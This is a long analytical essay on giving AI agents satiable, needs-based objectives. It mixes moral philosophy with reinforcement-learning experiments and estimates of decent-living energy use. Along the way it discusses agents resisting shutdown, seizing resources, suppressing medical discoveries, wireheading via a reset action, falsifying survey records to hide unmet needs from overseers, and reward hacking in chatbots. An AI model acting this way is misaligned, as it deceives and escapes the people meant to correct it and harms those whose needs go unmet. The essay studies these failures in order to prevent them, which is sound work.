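A fixed time limit does the most to limit what the agent can gain. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* argues that it also removes the agent's reason to keep checking whether it succeeded. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow had suggested that an agent told to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for extra resources, since gathering them would only delay the milk. But according to the essay, the agent could fetch the milk first and then convert the Earth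 into computers to confirm that it had done so. If the agent is told to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it does after that time can affect whether it succeeded. That seems right, provided the objective rewards the delivery itself and not the agent's confidence in it.

According to the essay, a yearly target could also be safe. An agent that has to make ten million paperclips every year might become slightly more certain that it has met this year's target by seizing the world's resources. But people might resist and stop next year's production, which is more likely than a counting error that has survived thousands of recounts. This argument works as long as people can resist. But an agent that cares about next year has much more reason to prevent the council from switching it off this year than an agent whose term ends in March.

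An agent responsible for a fixed term of ten winters can sell the seed grain and exhaust the soil in the tenth, because the eleventh doesn't count. The Brundtland Report (World Commission on Environment and Development, 1987) defines sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. An agent held to this standard wouldn't have to feed future residents, but it would have to leave them the means to feed themselves.

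The council then has to say what those means are. The economist Robert Solow thought we owe future people the capacity to be as well off as we are, rather than any particular thing. Gough objects that this offers little guidance, and that needs offer more. We can't know what people will want in a hundred years, but unless human biology changes a great deal, they will need water, nutrition, shelter and close relationships, as we do. So the council could require, say, 40 sacks of seed grain, soil no poorer than at the start and a clean river. This list is finite and the agent can complete it, but it doesn't protect anything the council forgot to include.

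### When the threshold moves

Even a one-year task for four people never ends if the standard rises as the agent works. Gough ties his threshold to the best level that anyone has reached or that current resources allow, and he expects knowledge of what people need to keep growing, as it has in medicine. This threshold is reasonable for judging a government, which can rarely do much to change the best level in the world, but a powerful agent might be able to change that level.

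Suppose the town's residents can expect 68 years in good health and people in the leading country can expect 73. If the threshold is fixed at 73, the town's agent can stop once it has added five years. If the threshold is the best level anywhere, the agent can also stop at 73, as long as the leading country stays where it is. But suppose that country has an agent with the same objective, and each agent aims one year above the threshold to be safe. When the town reaches 74, the other country is a year below the threshold, so its agent raises it to 75. The town's agent then aims for 76, and neither agent ever finishes.

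The feasible standard is more demanding, because the agent's own discoveries raise it. If the town scores 100 on a health index, and known methods can always improve the current score by 5 per cent, the agent starts 5 points short. It reaches 105, finds that 110.25 is now feasible, and carries on. After 14 rounds the town's health has nearly doubled to 198, but the shortfall has grown to 9.9 points, so the agent is doing worse by its own objective than when it started.

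An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid making discoveries. Suppose the town has treated every treatable patient, so the shortfall is zero. A new drug could then help 100 people with a previously untreatable disease, and the town can afford it for 60 of them. Sixty people are better off and nobody is worse off, but the shortfall rises from zero to 40 unmet needs. An agent that minimizes unmet needs would prefer that nobody invented the drug. Similarly, if the agent measures the town's shortfall against the leading country, it can reduce that shortfall from five years to two by making the country's residents less healthy. This resembles tampering with the measure, but the measure is working as its designers intended.

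A fixed threshold gives the agent no such reasons, but it goes out of date. Doctors first gave a patient insulin in January 1922. A list of treatments written in 1921 would have left it out, so an agent using that list would have counted the needs of people with diabetes as met while they died.

The council could compromise by fixing the level for ten years at a time, basing each new level on what other places had achieved. The agent would be responsible only for meeting the level set at the start of the period. A drug invented in the third year would then create no shortfall until the eleventh, so an agent that cares only about the current period has no reason to suppress it. That agent has no reason to look for such a drug either, unless the council asks. An agent that also cares about later periods again has something to gain by keeping the next level low.

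Ten years is too long to wait for some treatments. Before insulin, children with type 1 diabetes rarely lived more than a year or two after diagnosis, so a review in 1931 would have come too late for nearly all of those who fell ill in the 1920s. The council would need the power to raise the level between reviews, and would have to rely on doctors outside the agent's control to tell it when to do so.

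## Building satiable objectives into learning agents, and what tests found

So far, the town's agent has followed whatever objective the council wrote for it. In practice, developers train most agents, and a trained agent may not learn the objective they intended. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that earned more. To get an agent that stops at ten sacks, the council has to build the stopping point into the rewards or into how the agent learns from them. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in very small artificial worlds.

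### Rewarding relief

Food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built a theory of reward on this idea. Let h be a list of needs and D(h) the drive, a number that is zero when every need is met and grows as needs go unmet. At each step t, the agent receives

r = D(hₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁)

This is a homeostatic reward. It pays for bringing a need back towards its target level and pays nothing for going past it.

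The town could use squared shortfall as its drive. Ana, Ben and Cara are short by 1, 4 and 8 sacks, so the drive starts at 1 + 16 + 64 = 81. A first sack for Cara lowers it to 66 and gives the agent a reward of 15. An eleventh sack for Ana adds no reward. The agent can't gain by taking that first sack from Cara and giving it back, because it loses 15 and then regains 15.

If we add up the rewards over T steps, almost everything cancels:

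[D(h₀) − D(h₁)] + [D(h₁) − D(h₂)] + … + [D(hT₋₁) − D(hT)] = D(h₀) − D(hT)

The drive can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, which is 81 for the town. This holds even when people get hungry again, because their new hunger subtracts exactly as much from the total as the next meal adds.

But the total reward depends only on where the drive starts and ends. An agent that leaves Cara hungry all winter and feeds her on the last day earns the same as one that feeds her today. Developers can prevent this by discounting, which means multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step is a day, relieving the whole shortfall on the first day earns 81, while waiting until the hundredth day earns about 30. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) proves that the limit still holds with discounting. The discounted total equals the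 starting drive minus a penalty for every later step on which some need remains unmet, so it can't exceed the starting drive of 81.

### Meeting one objective before improving the next

Homeostatic reward has no place for the bandstand. A designer who wants the agent to secure food and then serve residents' wants can use thresholded lexicographic learning, which Zoltán Gábor and colleagues introduced in 1998. Many learning agents estimate a number Q for each action, the total reward they can expect if they take that action and then behave well. The thresholded version estimates a separate Q for each objective and limits all but the last. As *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes it, the limited value is

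min(τ, Q)

where τ is the threshold. The agent keeps the actions with the highest limited value on the most important objective and chooses among them by the next objective.

Suppose four residents need 40 sacks for the winter, and the agent has three plans.

| Plan | Sacks of rice | Limited at 40 | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 36 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 55 | 40 | 10 |

B and C tie on food, and B brings more enjoyment, so the agent picks B. An agent that gave each sack a fixed weight and added the enjoyment would never pick B, because at least one of the other options would always score higher. A beats B if a sack is worth less than 15 points of enjoyment, and C beats B if it is worth more than about 1.3. Peter Vamplew and colleagues found that thresholded learning does much better than a weighted sum in cases like this.

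The agent also has a weakness, because it compares the threshold only with the reward still to come and ignores what it has already received. Suppose that by midwinter it has stored 30 of the 40 sacks the town needs. One plan would bring the last ten sacks and a lot of enjoyment, while another would bring 25 but no enjoyment. Both 10 and 25 are below 40, so the agent picks the plan with 25 sacks, although the town needs only ten more. A designer can repair this case by having the agent add what is already in the store, but the agent then has to learn what to do for every possible level of stock.

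Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, find a more general problem. Ordinary Q-learning uses an equation that calculates the value of an action from the values of the actions that follow it. That equation doesn't hold once objectives have thresholds and priorities, so the agent isn't guaranteed to learn the right behaviour. They show that agents can fail to reach the goal at all in a common kind of task, where the main objective is to reach a goal and the lesser objectives concern the route. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the agent's behaviour directly. Each adjustment improves the most important objective still below its threshold, in a direction chosen to avoid making more important ones worse.

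Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithms learn the right behaviour, but the proof is for strict priority without thresholds. Their agent would choose plan C, because 55 sacks are more than 40, and would consider enjoyment only among plans that were practically equal on food. So the proof doesn't cover an agent that has to recognize when people have enough.

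For one family of algorithms, the proof also requires the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. In the town, that would include leaving the granary empty in January. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms aim for safe behaviour at the end of learning and don't guarantee it during learning. Developers would therefore have to train such an agent in a simulation, and how well it met people's needs would depend on how closely the simulation matched the town.

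Kyle Wray and colleagues use a different kind of limit, which they call slack: how much worse than the best possible result the designer will accept. Tercan and Prabhu compare a slack of "at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest route" with a fixed threshold of "within 30 minutes". With slack, the designer doesn't need to know in advance what is achievable, but the standard rises when the agent discovers a better result, as it does when a threshold depends on the best feasible level.

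Later work has extended the approach without removing these difficulties. *LPPG-RL* (2025) enforces a strict order of priorities when actions vary continuously, such as steering or setting a speed. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies neural networks that learn to care for others, discusses another method, blocking unsafe actions outright so that protecting people comes first during training. Developers then need a reliable way to tell which actions are unsafe.

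### Aiming for a range

Dima and colleagues' agent uses no rewards and instead aims for an average result within a target range. At each step it first picks an action freely, possibly for reasons unrelated to the target, such as caution. If that action would push the average out of the range, the agent mixes in another action that pushes the other way.

Suppose the council asks for an average of between 9 and 11 sacks of rice per household. The agent's most cautious plan delivers 8, and another plan delivers 14. If the agent uses the cautious plan five times in six and the other plan the rest of the time, the average is 9, which meets the target without the agent ever looking for the plan that delivers the most rice.

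To choose an action, the agent could, for example, stay close to how people usually do the job, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause great disorder in the world. Dima and colleagues advise against optimizing these criteria too. They suggest using them to make some actions more likely than others, because an action picked at random from those that are good enough is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

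In the rice example, households go short five times in six, although the average meets the target. The method also allows targets for probabilities, which the council can use to do better. For example, it could require at least a 99 per cent chance that each resident has enough, and at most a 0.1 per cent chance that anyone loses a home. If both targets are feasible, the agent meets them and has no reason to raise the 99 per cent chance further.

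Of the three designs, this design is closest to what a council would want from an agent that serves needs. It also requires the most from the designer, because the agent needs a model of every situation it could reach and the probability of each. Nobody has such a complete model of a town. Dima and colleagues think an agent could learn the necessary values by trial and error, and they report encouraging early experiments with a single measure. But once the agent relies on learned estimates, the proof that it will meet its targets no longer applies directly.

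### An agent that could reset its own needs

A limit on total reward should make cheating less attractive, because it also limits what the agent can gain by cheating. Metoyer tested this with agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple puzzles on a grid. In one puzzle, DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and less the longer it takes.

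The agent also had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new parts of the grid, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little with every step. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75, and the agent could earn at most that much from relief. Metoyer gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward instead of doing the task.

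Each agent trained for two million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Metoyer ran every combination of two growth rates and two training methods 20 times. One method rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs per step | Learning signal rescaled? | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
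| 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Altogether, 71 of 80 runs solved DoorKey without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. In a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a ball. All 20 runs without the reset solved it, and none with the reset did.

Solving the puzzle could earn more reward than resetting without solving it, so higher reward doesn't explain the agents' behavior. An agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.75, however often it resets its needs. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes about 17 steps, which earns about 0.98 for the task alone before discounting. After training, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found a solution that earned more than 0.75 on every one. For DoorKey with the reset available, the best solutions used the reset once or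 twice before going to the goal and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

The agents hadn't come to rely heavily on the reset either. A random agent with seven actions would choose it on about 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents chose it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster. Otherwise they behaved almost at random. They picked up the key in most attempts but opened the door in only about one in six.

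Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that the reset made the needs useless as a guide. An agent that has no reset must pick up the key and open the door to get much relief, so seeking relief takes it through the puzzle. When the reset is available, even an agent acting at random hits it every few steps and collects nearly all the available relief. The remaining rewards mostly teach the agent when to press the reset, and they may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The records fit this account. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early in training, but 77 of those 79 runs ended in failure. The agent had partly learned the route first in only 7 of those 77.

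With the ceiling, abandoning the task was never the best option, as expected from the argument for ceilings, but the agents failed to learn the best option. In DoorKey with the rescaled signal, agents that could reset their needs solved the task in 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 for agents with no needs, which received only the task reward, and 20 for agents with needs they couldn't reset.

Charging for the reset fixed the problem, at least in DoorKey with slowly growing needs and the rescaled signal.

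| Price per reset | Runs that solved the puzzle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted in writing that only about three runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1 for using the reset. On a smaller version of the grid, the best strategy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. A penalty just below that level hardly helped, and one well above it worked every time. Metoyer didn't test penalties in between, or any penalty in KeyCorridor.

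Some agents without a reset also learned to pick up and drop the key repeatedly, because each pick-up relieved a need. This happened only with the rescaled signal, in 18 of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/30 per step and in none of 20 when they grew by 1/160. The total reward for this behavior was negative because the other two needs kept growing. In KeyCorridor, agents did the same thing early in training but later stopped.

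These results come from two small puzzles and one learning algorithm. Metoyer left most of the algorithm's settings unchanged, including the one that controls how much it encourages random behaviour. A different setting might have prevented the agents' failures, but the results still refute the general claim that a bounded reward is safe because an agent has little to gain by exploiting it.

The needs in these experiments were also the agent's own. The town's agent would learn about residents' hunger from store records, clinic reports and surveys, so its equivalent of pressing the reset button would be changing those records. Metoyer's agents harmed nobody by pressing the button, but if the town's agent edits a survey, Cara is still hungry and the council no longer knows it. A penalty for tampering is also harder to apply in a town. The program in the puzzle deducted it automatically, whereas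 the council would have to notice each false entry. It would help if the figures that determine the agent's reward came from people whose reports it couldn't alter.

### Keeping several needs in balance

Even without a way to cheat, agents often learn badly when too much is as bad as too little. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests this with a set of grid tasks. In the simplest, an agent earns points for eating, with no limit. In another, it also loses points whenever its food level is too low or too high, and in a third it has to manage both food and drink. Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network, for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. The grid layout changed between episodes.

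| Task | Random agent | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Keep food in a healthy range | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

The best agents learned to eat almost perfectly when more was always better, but did no better than an agent acting at random when they had to stop at the right level. A few simple handwritten rules did well, so the task was feasible. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, raising the best score for food alone to −72.91.

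Some of the scores are evidence against the natural conclusion that these agents were greedy. Several agents scored exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. This would be consistent with an agent that never ate or drank, although the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Language models might do better, since a designer can tell them the target. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested two, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on tasks without a grid. Each task lasted 100 steps, and each model attempted each task ten times. At every step, the model read the rules, the full history and its latest scores, and replied with how much to consume.

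With a single need, each model had to keep a level near its target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model received one point for each unit it consumed, but lost ten points for each unit of distance from the target whenever the level was more than ten units away. Both models mostly kept the level near its target.

With two independent needs, runs often started well and then went wrong. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then began raising one of them, which ended 227 above its target of 100. In another run, it increased its consumption by five units almost every time it acted on that need, and the level ended nearly 11,000 above the target. For one reply near the end, it received 320 points for consumption and a penalty of more than 100,000 for the excess. After it was shown both numbers, it consumed another 325 units.

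Another task had two goods with no upper limit but diminishing returns, so the best strategy was to collect them evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started that way, then put all ten of its units per step into the first good for most of the run. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. By then, another unit of the second was worth about seven times as much as another unit of the first. An explicit reminder to balance the goods improved results but didn't prevent such failures.

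Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe these failures as systematic, but some runs went well from start to finish. They published step-by-step logs but no overall failure rates, so we can say that the models often failed with several needs, but we can't give a percentage. They suspect that the models may copy their own recent replies, so that a few large numbers in a row lead to more. They also suggest that training may teach models to add up separate goals, so that a large amount of one seems to make up for a lack of another. There is little direct evidence for either explanation yet.

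Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well pass these tests. The pattern is still worth checking for, because a council using Doyal and Gough's list would have to watch eleven needs. Testing an agent on food alone, or for only 20 steps, could miss this kind of failure.

### When the level is out of reach

An agent that looks for something good enough can also have trouble when nothing is. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. It values each option by

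(share of past choices) × (average success − level)

and picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the agent sends patients to one of two clinics. The first cures 80 per cent of them and the second 50 per cent. If the level is 65 per cent, only the first clinic passes. Sending more patients there raises its value further, so the agent settles on it. With a level of 100 per cent, both clinics fall short, and each patient sent to a clinic makes its value worse. The agent therefore keeps switching to whichever clinic has had fewer patients relative to its shortfall. In the long run, the two values have to stay about equal:

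share of first × 0.2 = share of second × 0.5

The first clinic gets five patients for every two that go to the second, which is worse. Out of 7,000 patients, 2,000 go to the second clinic, and about 600 of those stay ill but would have recovered at the first. An agent that maximized cures would learn to send nearly everyone to the first clinic, so a threshold that is too high does more harm here than having no threshold.

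Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations with eight options each. When they set the level between the best and second-best options, the agent soon settled. When they set it at 100 per cent, the agent never stopped exploring, and its losses grew steadily throughout the simulation. When they let the agent lower its level towards the best success rate it had found, the losses shrank.

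This repair is sensible for choosing a clinic, but using it to decide whether needs are met would be dangerous. If the level falls to 80 per cent because no clinic does better, the 20 per cent of patients who remain ill no longer count as a shortfall. The council would do better to keep both a level that guides the agent's choices and can adapt to what is possible, and a fixed record of who is still in need. This result depends on the way the formula weights options by how often the agent has tried them, so other satisficing agents may handle unreachable levels differently.

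### Capped scores in language-model training

When developers train a chatbot to score well on a reward function fitted to human preferences, after a while the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse, for example because they become long and repetitive. This problem, called reward hacking, is much like the rice maximizer's. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether limits on the reward prevent it.

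In one experiment, researchers capped a chatbot's score at 5 or at other values. Lower caps led to lower scores but better answers, as judged by another language model. Penalizing the chatbot for moving far from its starting behaviour had a similar effect.

Their own method uses a curve that levels off. It compares each answer's score with that of a reference answer and converts the difference d into

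1 / (1 + e^(−d))

An answer that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 5 points higher earns about 0.993, and one 10 points higher earns about 0.99995. The chatbot therefore gains a lot by becoming better than the reference, but almost nothing by raising its score to extremes.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward. They then compared its answers to a standard set of questions with those it gave before this stage of training, correcting for length.

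| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Original score, no limit | 0.1% |
| Score held within a band around its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| Levelling-off curve | 70.8% |

The band failed completely, although it limits the reward at any given moment. One likely reason is that its upper limit follows the average, which rises as the chatbot learns to score higher. A need threshold tied to the best result so far would rise in a similar way. This can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling between the lowest and highest scores worked well, even though those scores also change during training.

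The levelling-off curve also kept training stable for larger models. Without it, Gemma2-9B collapsed until it won no comparisons. But the curve did little to improve the chatbot's peak performance during training. Its main benefit was to keep the chatbot good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. It helped less with Qwen3-4B-Base, which showed no clear collapse without it, and with a training method that has no separate network for predicting rewards. Fu and colleagues think extreme rewards do much of their damage by disrupting the reward-predicting network. If so, the curve worked partly by making learning easier, which is a different benefit from giving a trained agent no reason to go too far.

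The curve is bounded but not satiable, so a chatbot can always gain a little by scoring higher. The scores measure people's preferences among answers rather than needs, which supports the earlier point that a designer can usefully cap preferences too.

A threshold can also apply after training, when a chatbot generates a response. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximizes one reward while requiring others only to reach set levels. A council that pursued wants on the condition that needs were met would be doing the same, and the wants would still have no ceiling.

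## What to do with resources left after needs are met

The town's agent has 20 sacks of rice. It uses 13 to bring Ana, Ben and Cara up to ten sacks each, which leaves 7. Dan already has 30. An objective that covers only needs doesn't determine who should get the 7 sacks, or whether anyone should. The remainder could be far larger in a rich economy, and the larger it is, the less of the agent's work such an objective would determine.

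### How large the remainder could be

Energy is a convenient measure because nearly every good and service takes some. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much energy it would take to give everyone a decent life in 2050. It lists material requirements with a quantity for each, such as 15 square metres of housing per person, 50 litres of water a day, and one laptop for a household of four. It then multiplies each quantity by the energy needed to provide it with the most efficient technology available, including the energy used to make the goods, and adds up the results.

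The total is 149 exajoules a year, or 15.3 gigajoules per person. (A gigajoule is roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol.) That is over 60 per cent less than the world was using when they wrote, although they expect the population to be about 30 per cent larger by 2050. But smaller households, more meat, more flying and less advanced technology would raise the total to about 40 gigajoules per person, or nearly 400 exajoules, which would leave very little of the 418 exajoules the world used in 2019.

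*How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (Hickel and Sullivan, 2024) uses a later version of the model and assumes a population of 8.5 billion in 2050. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) uses recent consumption and allows for inequality. A country's average has to be well above the minimum before its poorest tenth reach that minimum. In India, for example, a decent life takes about 20.5 gigajoules per person, but with present inequality the average would have to rise from 17 to about 38 for the poorest tenth to get that much.

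| Assumption | Energy needed per person per year | Share of current world use |
|---|---|---|
| 2050, most efficient technology | 14.7 GJ | 30% |
| 2050, widely used technology | 21.5 GJ | 44% |
| Recent years, everyone at the minimum | 22 GJ | 40% |
| Recent years, present inequality within countries | 43 GJ | 78% |

So there seems to be a remainder even if inequality within countries stays as it is. But about half of countries use too little energy to give everyone a decent life, while consumption is growing four times faster in countries that already use more than enough. Like Dan's 20 spare sacks, most of the world's remainder belongs to somebody, so an agent that isn't allowed to redistribute it could use only what the agent newly produces.

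Bringing everyone up to the minimum would take far fewer resources than providing the minimum from scratch. In *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026) estimate that closing the gap in the most efficient way would require materials equal to 7 per cent of the world's use in 2015 and produce greenhouse gases equal to 1 per cent of its emissions that year. A review of 96 studies, *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), concludes that decent living for all would take less energy than affluence beyond that level.

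McElroy and O'Neill (2024), in *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all*, reach a much less encouraging result. They estimate the energy and labour needed to supply British spending, using the world's supply chains as they stood in 2012. On this method, a decent life takes 89 gigajoules of energy per person and a 26-hour working week, but the budget for it leaves out beds, cutlery, police and childcare. The standard that British focus groups considered the minimum acceptable takes 165 gigajoules and a 53-hour week. What people actually consumed took a world average of about 37 hours, so by the focus groups' standard nothing is left over.

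The two methods probably err in opposite directions. Millward-Hopkins and Steinberger's team acknowledge that adding up a list tends to give too low a figure, because a modeller is more likely to forget something than to count it twice. McElroy and O'Neill's method probably gives too high a figure, because it assumes that present waste will continue. They conclude that supply chains have to improve dramatically. A capable agent might well improve them, and would then have a large amount of resources left over.

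### If nothing above the threshold matters

Frankfurt's view that inequality doesn't matter once everyone has enough is an example of what the philosopher Paula Casal calls the "negative thesis" of sufficientarianism, which holds that no further principles of distribution apply above the threshold. An agent that accepted this thesis would have no reason of fairness to share out the 7 sacks instead of giving them all to Dan. Knight points out that the thesis still leaves room for aims that aren't about distribution, such as maximizing total welfare. If the agent has no such aim either, it has no reason to keep the rice from rotting.

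Casal objects with a hospital example, which Timmer quotes. The hospital already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation of luxuries, including delicious meals and the best films in the world, and its administrators arbitrarily give them all to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though every other patient still has enough.

Some defenders of the negative thesis accept the result. David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen think indifference is plausible once people are free from duress. Robert Huseby sets the threshold at contentment, and notes that people may find it harder to be content when many others are much better off. On his view, giving Dan a mountain of rice could mean that ten sacks are no longer enough for Ana. The agent would then have to consider inequality, but only where it creates a shortfall. This helps with great differences in wealth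 but not with the hospital, where most patients could presumably be content without the films.

Another defence sets the threshold at the point where a person can't become better off in any way that matters to justice, so nobody above it could complain about missing out. This works for calories but less well for the 7 sacks, since Dan can turn rice into beer and Ana could sell hers.

*Why not More Equality?* distinguishes indifference to inequality above the threshold from agnosticism about it, a more cautious position that it attributes to the philosopher Liam Shields. If the council is sure that the distribution doesn't matter, the agent can hand out the 7 sacks in whatever way is easiest, but if the council hasn't decided, the agent should keep them dry and wait. The designer has to build in this waiting, because an objective that gives every distribution the same score can't represent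 the council's doubt.

### Serving wants second, without a limit

The council could instead tell the agent to satisfy wants as far as possible once everyone's needs are met. If the agent measures wants by what people would pay, it gives Dan all 7 sacks, because they are worth 21 coins to him and only 7 to the others. Once that rice is gone, the agent has a reason to get more for him.

Meeting needs first therefore only delays the unlimited objective. On Hickel and Sullivan's figures, an agent that ran the world economy this way would use 30 to 44 per cent of today's energy on needs and then act as an ordinary preference maximizer with the rest. This assumes that the council lets it treat needs as met when some small risk remains, since otherwise it would never move on to wants. It would also clear the woodland to grow barley if residents paid more for beer than they would pay to keep the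 trees.

A designer who wants a single score might add the two aims together and give needs a very large weight:

U = 1,000,000 × N + W

Here N is the share of residents whose needs are met, so the first term can't exceed a million. W measures how far wants are satisfied and has no limit. Suppose ordinary work meets every need but no further wants, which scores 1,000,000. A gamble would meet every need and also satisfy wants worth W if it succeeded, but would leave everyone with nothing if it failed. The agent takes the gamble when its chance of success exceeds

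1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + W)

| Wants the agent could satisfy by winning (W) | Chance of success above which it gambles |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 100,000,000 | 1% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.01% |

The needs term controls the agent's choices while the agent can do only small things, but the wants term controls them once it can do very large things. At the bottom of the table, the agent would risk every resident's food for a one-in-5,000 chance of winning. It would even let everyone starve for certain if that raised W by more than a million. Increasing the weight on needs to a billion only makes the required gain in W a thousand times larger.

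If needs have strict priority over wants, the agent can't sacrifice anyone's needs to satisfy wants, no matter how many. But it would still have a reason to keep gathering resources without limit in ways that don't endanger anyone's needs, and a very powerful agent could find many such ways.

Capping both terms does more to prevent this kind of gamble. If wants can add at most 10,000 points, the agent takes the gamble only if the chance of success is above 99 per cent. If ordinary work already provides 9,000 of those points, the chance has to be above 99.9 per cent. But the council then has to choose a cap for wants as well as a threshold for needs, and wants beyond the cap count for nothing.

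The council could also leave the objective unchanged and limit what the agent can do, for instance by keeping it off other people's land and giving it a fixed budget. This works as long as the limits hold. But an agent with an unlimited term in its objective gains by getting around the limits, and it gains more if it could do more outside them. The limits are easier to keep if the objective is capped as well.

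Capping both needs and wants still fails if the agent has another, unlimited aim that nobody noticed. Suppose training leaves it with a slight liking for complete records, worth a millionth of a point per page. While people are hungry, this hardly affects what the agent does. Once needs and wants have both reached their caps, writing more pages is the only way left to raise the score, so the agent has a reason to turn all the remaining resources into records.

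Some people hope that if an AI system cared mostly about other things but a little about people, that concern might take over once its other aims were satisfied. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against relying on this. It says that instilling some human values in a machine isn't the same as instilling all of them with a low weight. It adds that the system's other preferences would distort its concern for people, so it might preserve them only after altering them to suit itself. This warning seems right, because whatever unlimited term is left will control the remaining resources, whether or not people like what it measures.

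### A different rule above the threshold

In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), Shields proposes a middle way between indifference to surplus resources and unlimited wants. He argues that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, our reasons for benefiting them further change in nature. Under this "shift thesis", extra resources can still matter after people have enough.

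Timmer thinks three claims define sufficientarianism better than the negative thesis or the shift thesis does. His priority claim is that benefits in some ranges take priority, for their own sake, over benefits in others. His continuum claim is that at least two of these ranges lie on one scale, as nine sacks and eleven sacks do. His deficiency claim is that lower ranges have more priority. None of these claims implies indifference above the threshold, so a sufficientarian can add whatever "range principle" seems right there.

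Schooling shows why someone might want different principles above and below the threshold. A child first needs enough schooling to read and count. Schooling beyond that also gives the child an advantage over other children, so we might start to care about equality. Who gets the 7 sacks could likewise depend on which principle the council adds.

| Rule above the threshold | Final stocks (Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan) | Would the agent ever finish? |
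|---|---|---|
| Narrow the gaps between residents | 12⅓, 12⅓, 12⅓, 30 | Yes, once everyone has 30 |
| Give extra weight to whoever has less | 12⅓, 12⅓, 12⅓, 30 | No |
| Satisfy the wants people would pay most for | 10, 10, 10, 37 | No |

The first two rules divide 7 sacks the same way but lead to very different behaviour with a thousand. An agent that narrows gaps needs 60 sacks to bring everyone level with Dan and has nothing to gain after that. An agent that gives extra weight to the worse off keeps going, because it still values another sack for anyone. The shift thesis is compatible with all three rules, so it can't by itself make the agent safe. The designer has to check whether each rule gives the agent a point at which to stop.

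Some sufficientarians, including Yitzhak Benbaji and Huseby, use more than one threshold. Suppose 12 sacks would let a household have guests, and 15 would let it keep a pig. With a second threshold at 12, the agent gives Ana, Ben and Cara two more sacks each and has one left. If the council adds a third threshold at 15, the three households need 9 more sacks in total. The agent is short of rice again, so it has a reason to look for more.

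McElroy and O'Neill's two standards show the same thing on a larger scale. An agent could meet the lower standard with working hours to spare but would fall far short of the higher one. With a finite list of thresholds, the agent can stop once it meets the last one, but every threshold added above its reach gives it a reason to keep going. It is safer to let the agent finish one level and then have the council decide whether to set the next. By then, the council should be able to see whether the town can reach that next level by ordinary means.

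### An upper limit for people

The political philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term "limitarianism" for the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. Sustainability researchers have a related idea, the "consumption corridor", which runs between the minimum everyone needs for a good life and the maximum a person can consume without preventing others from having one.

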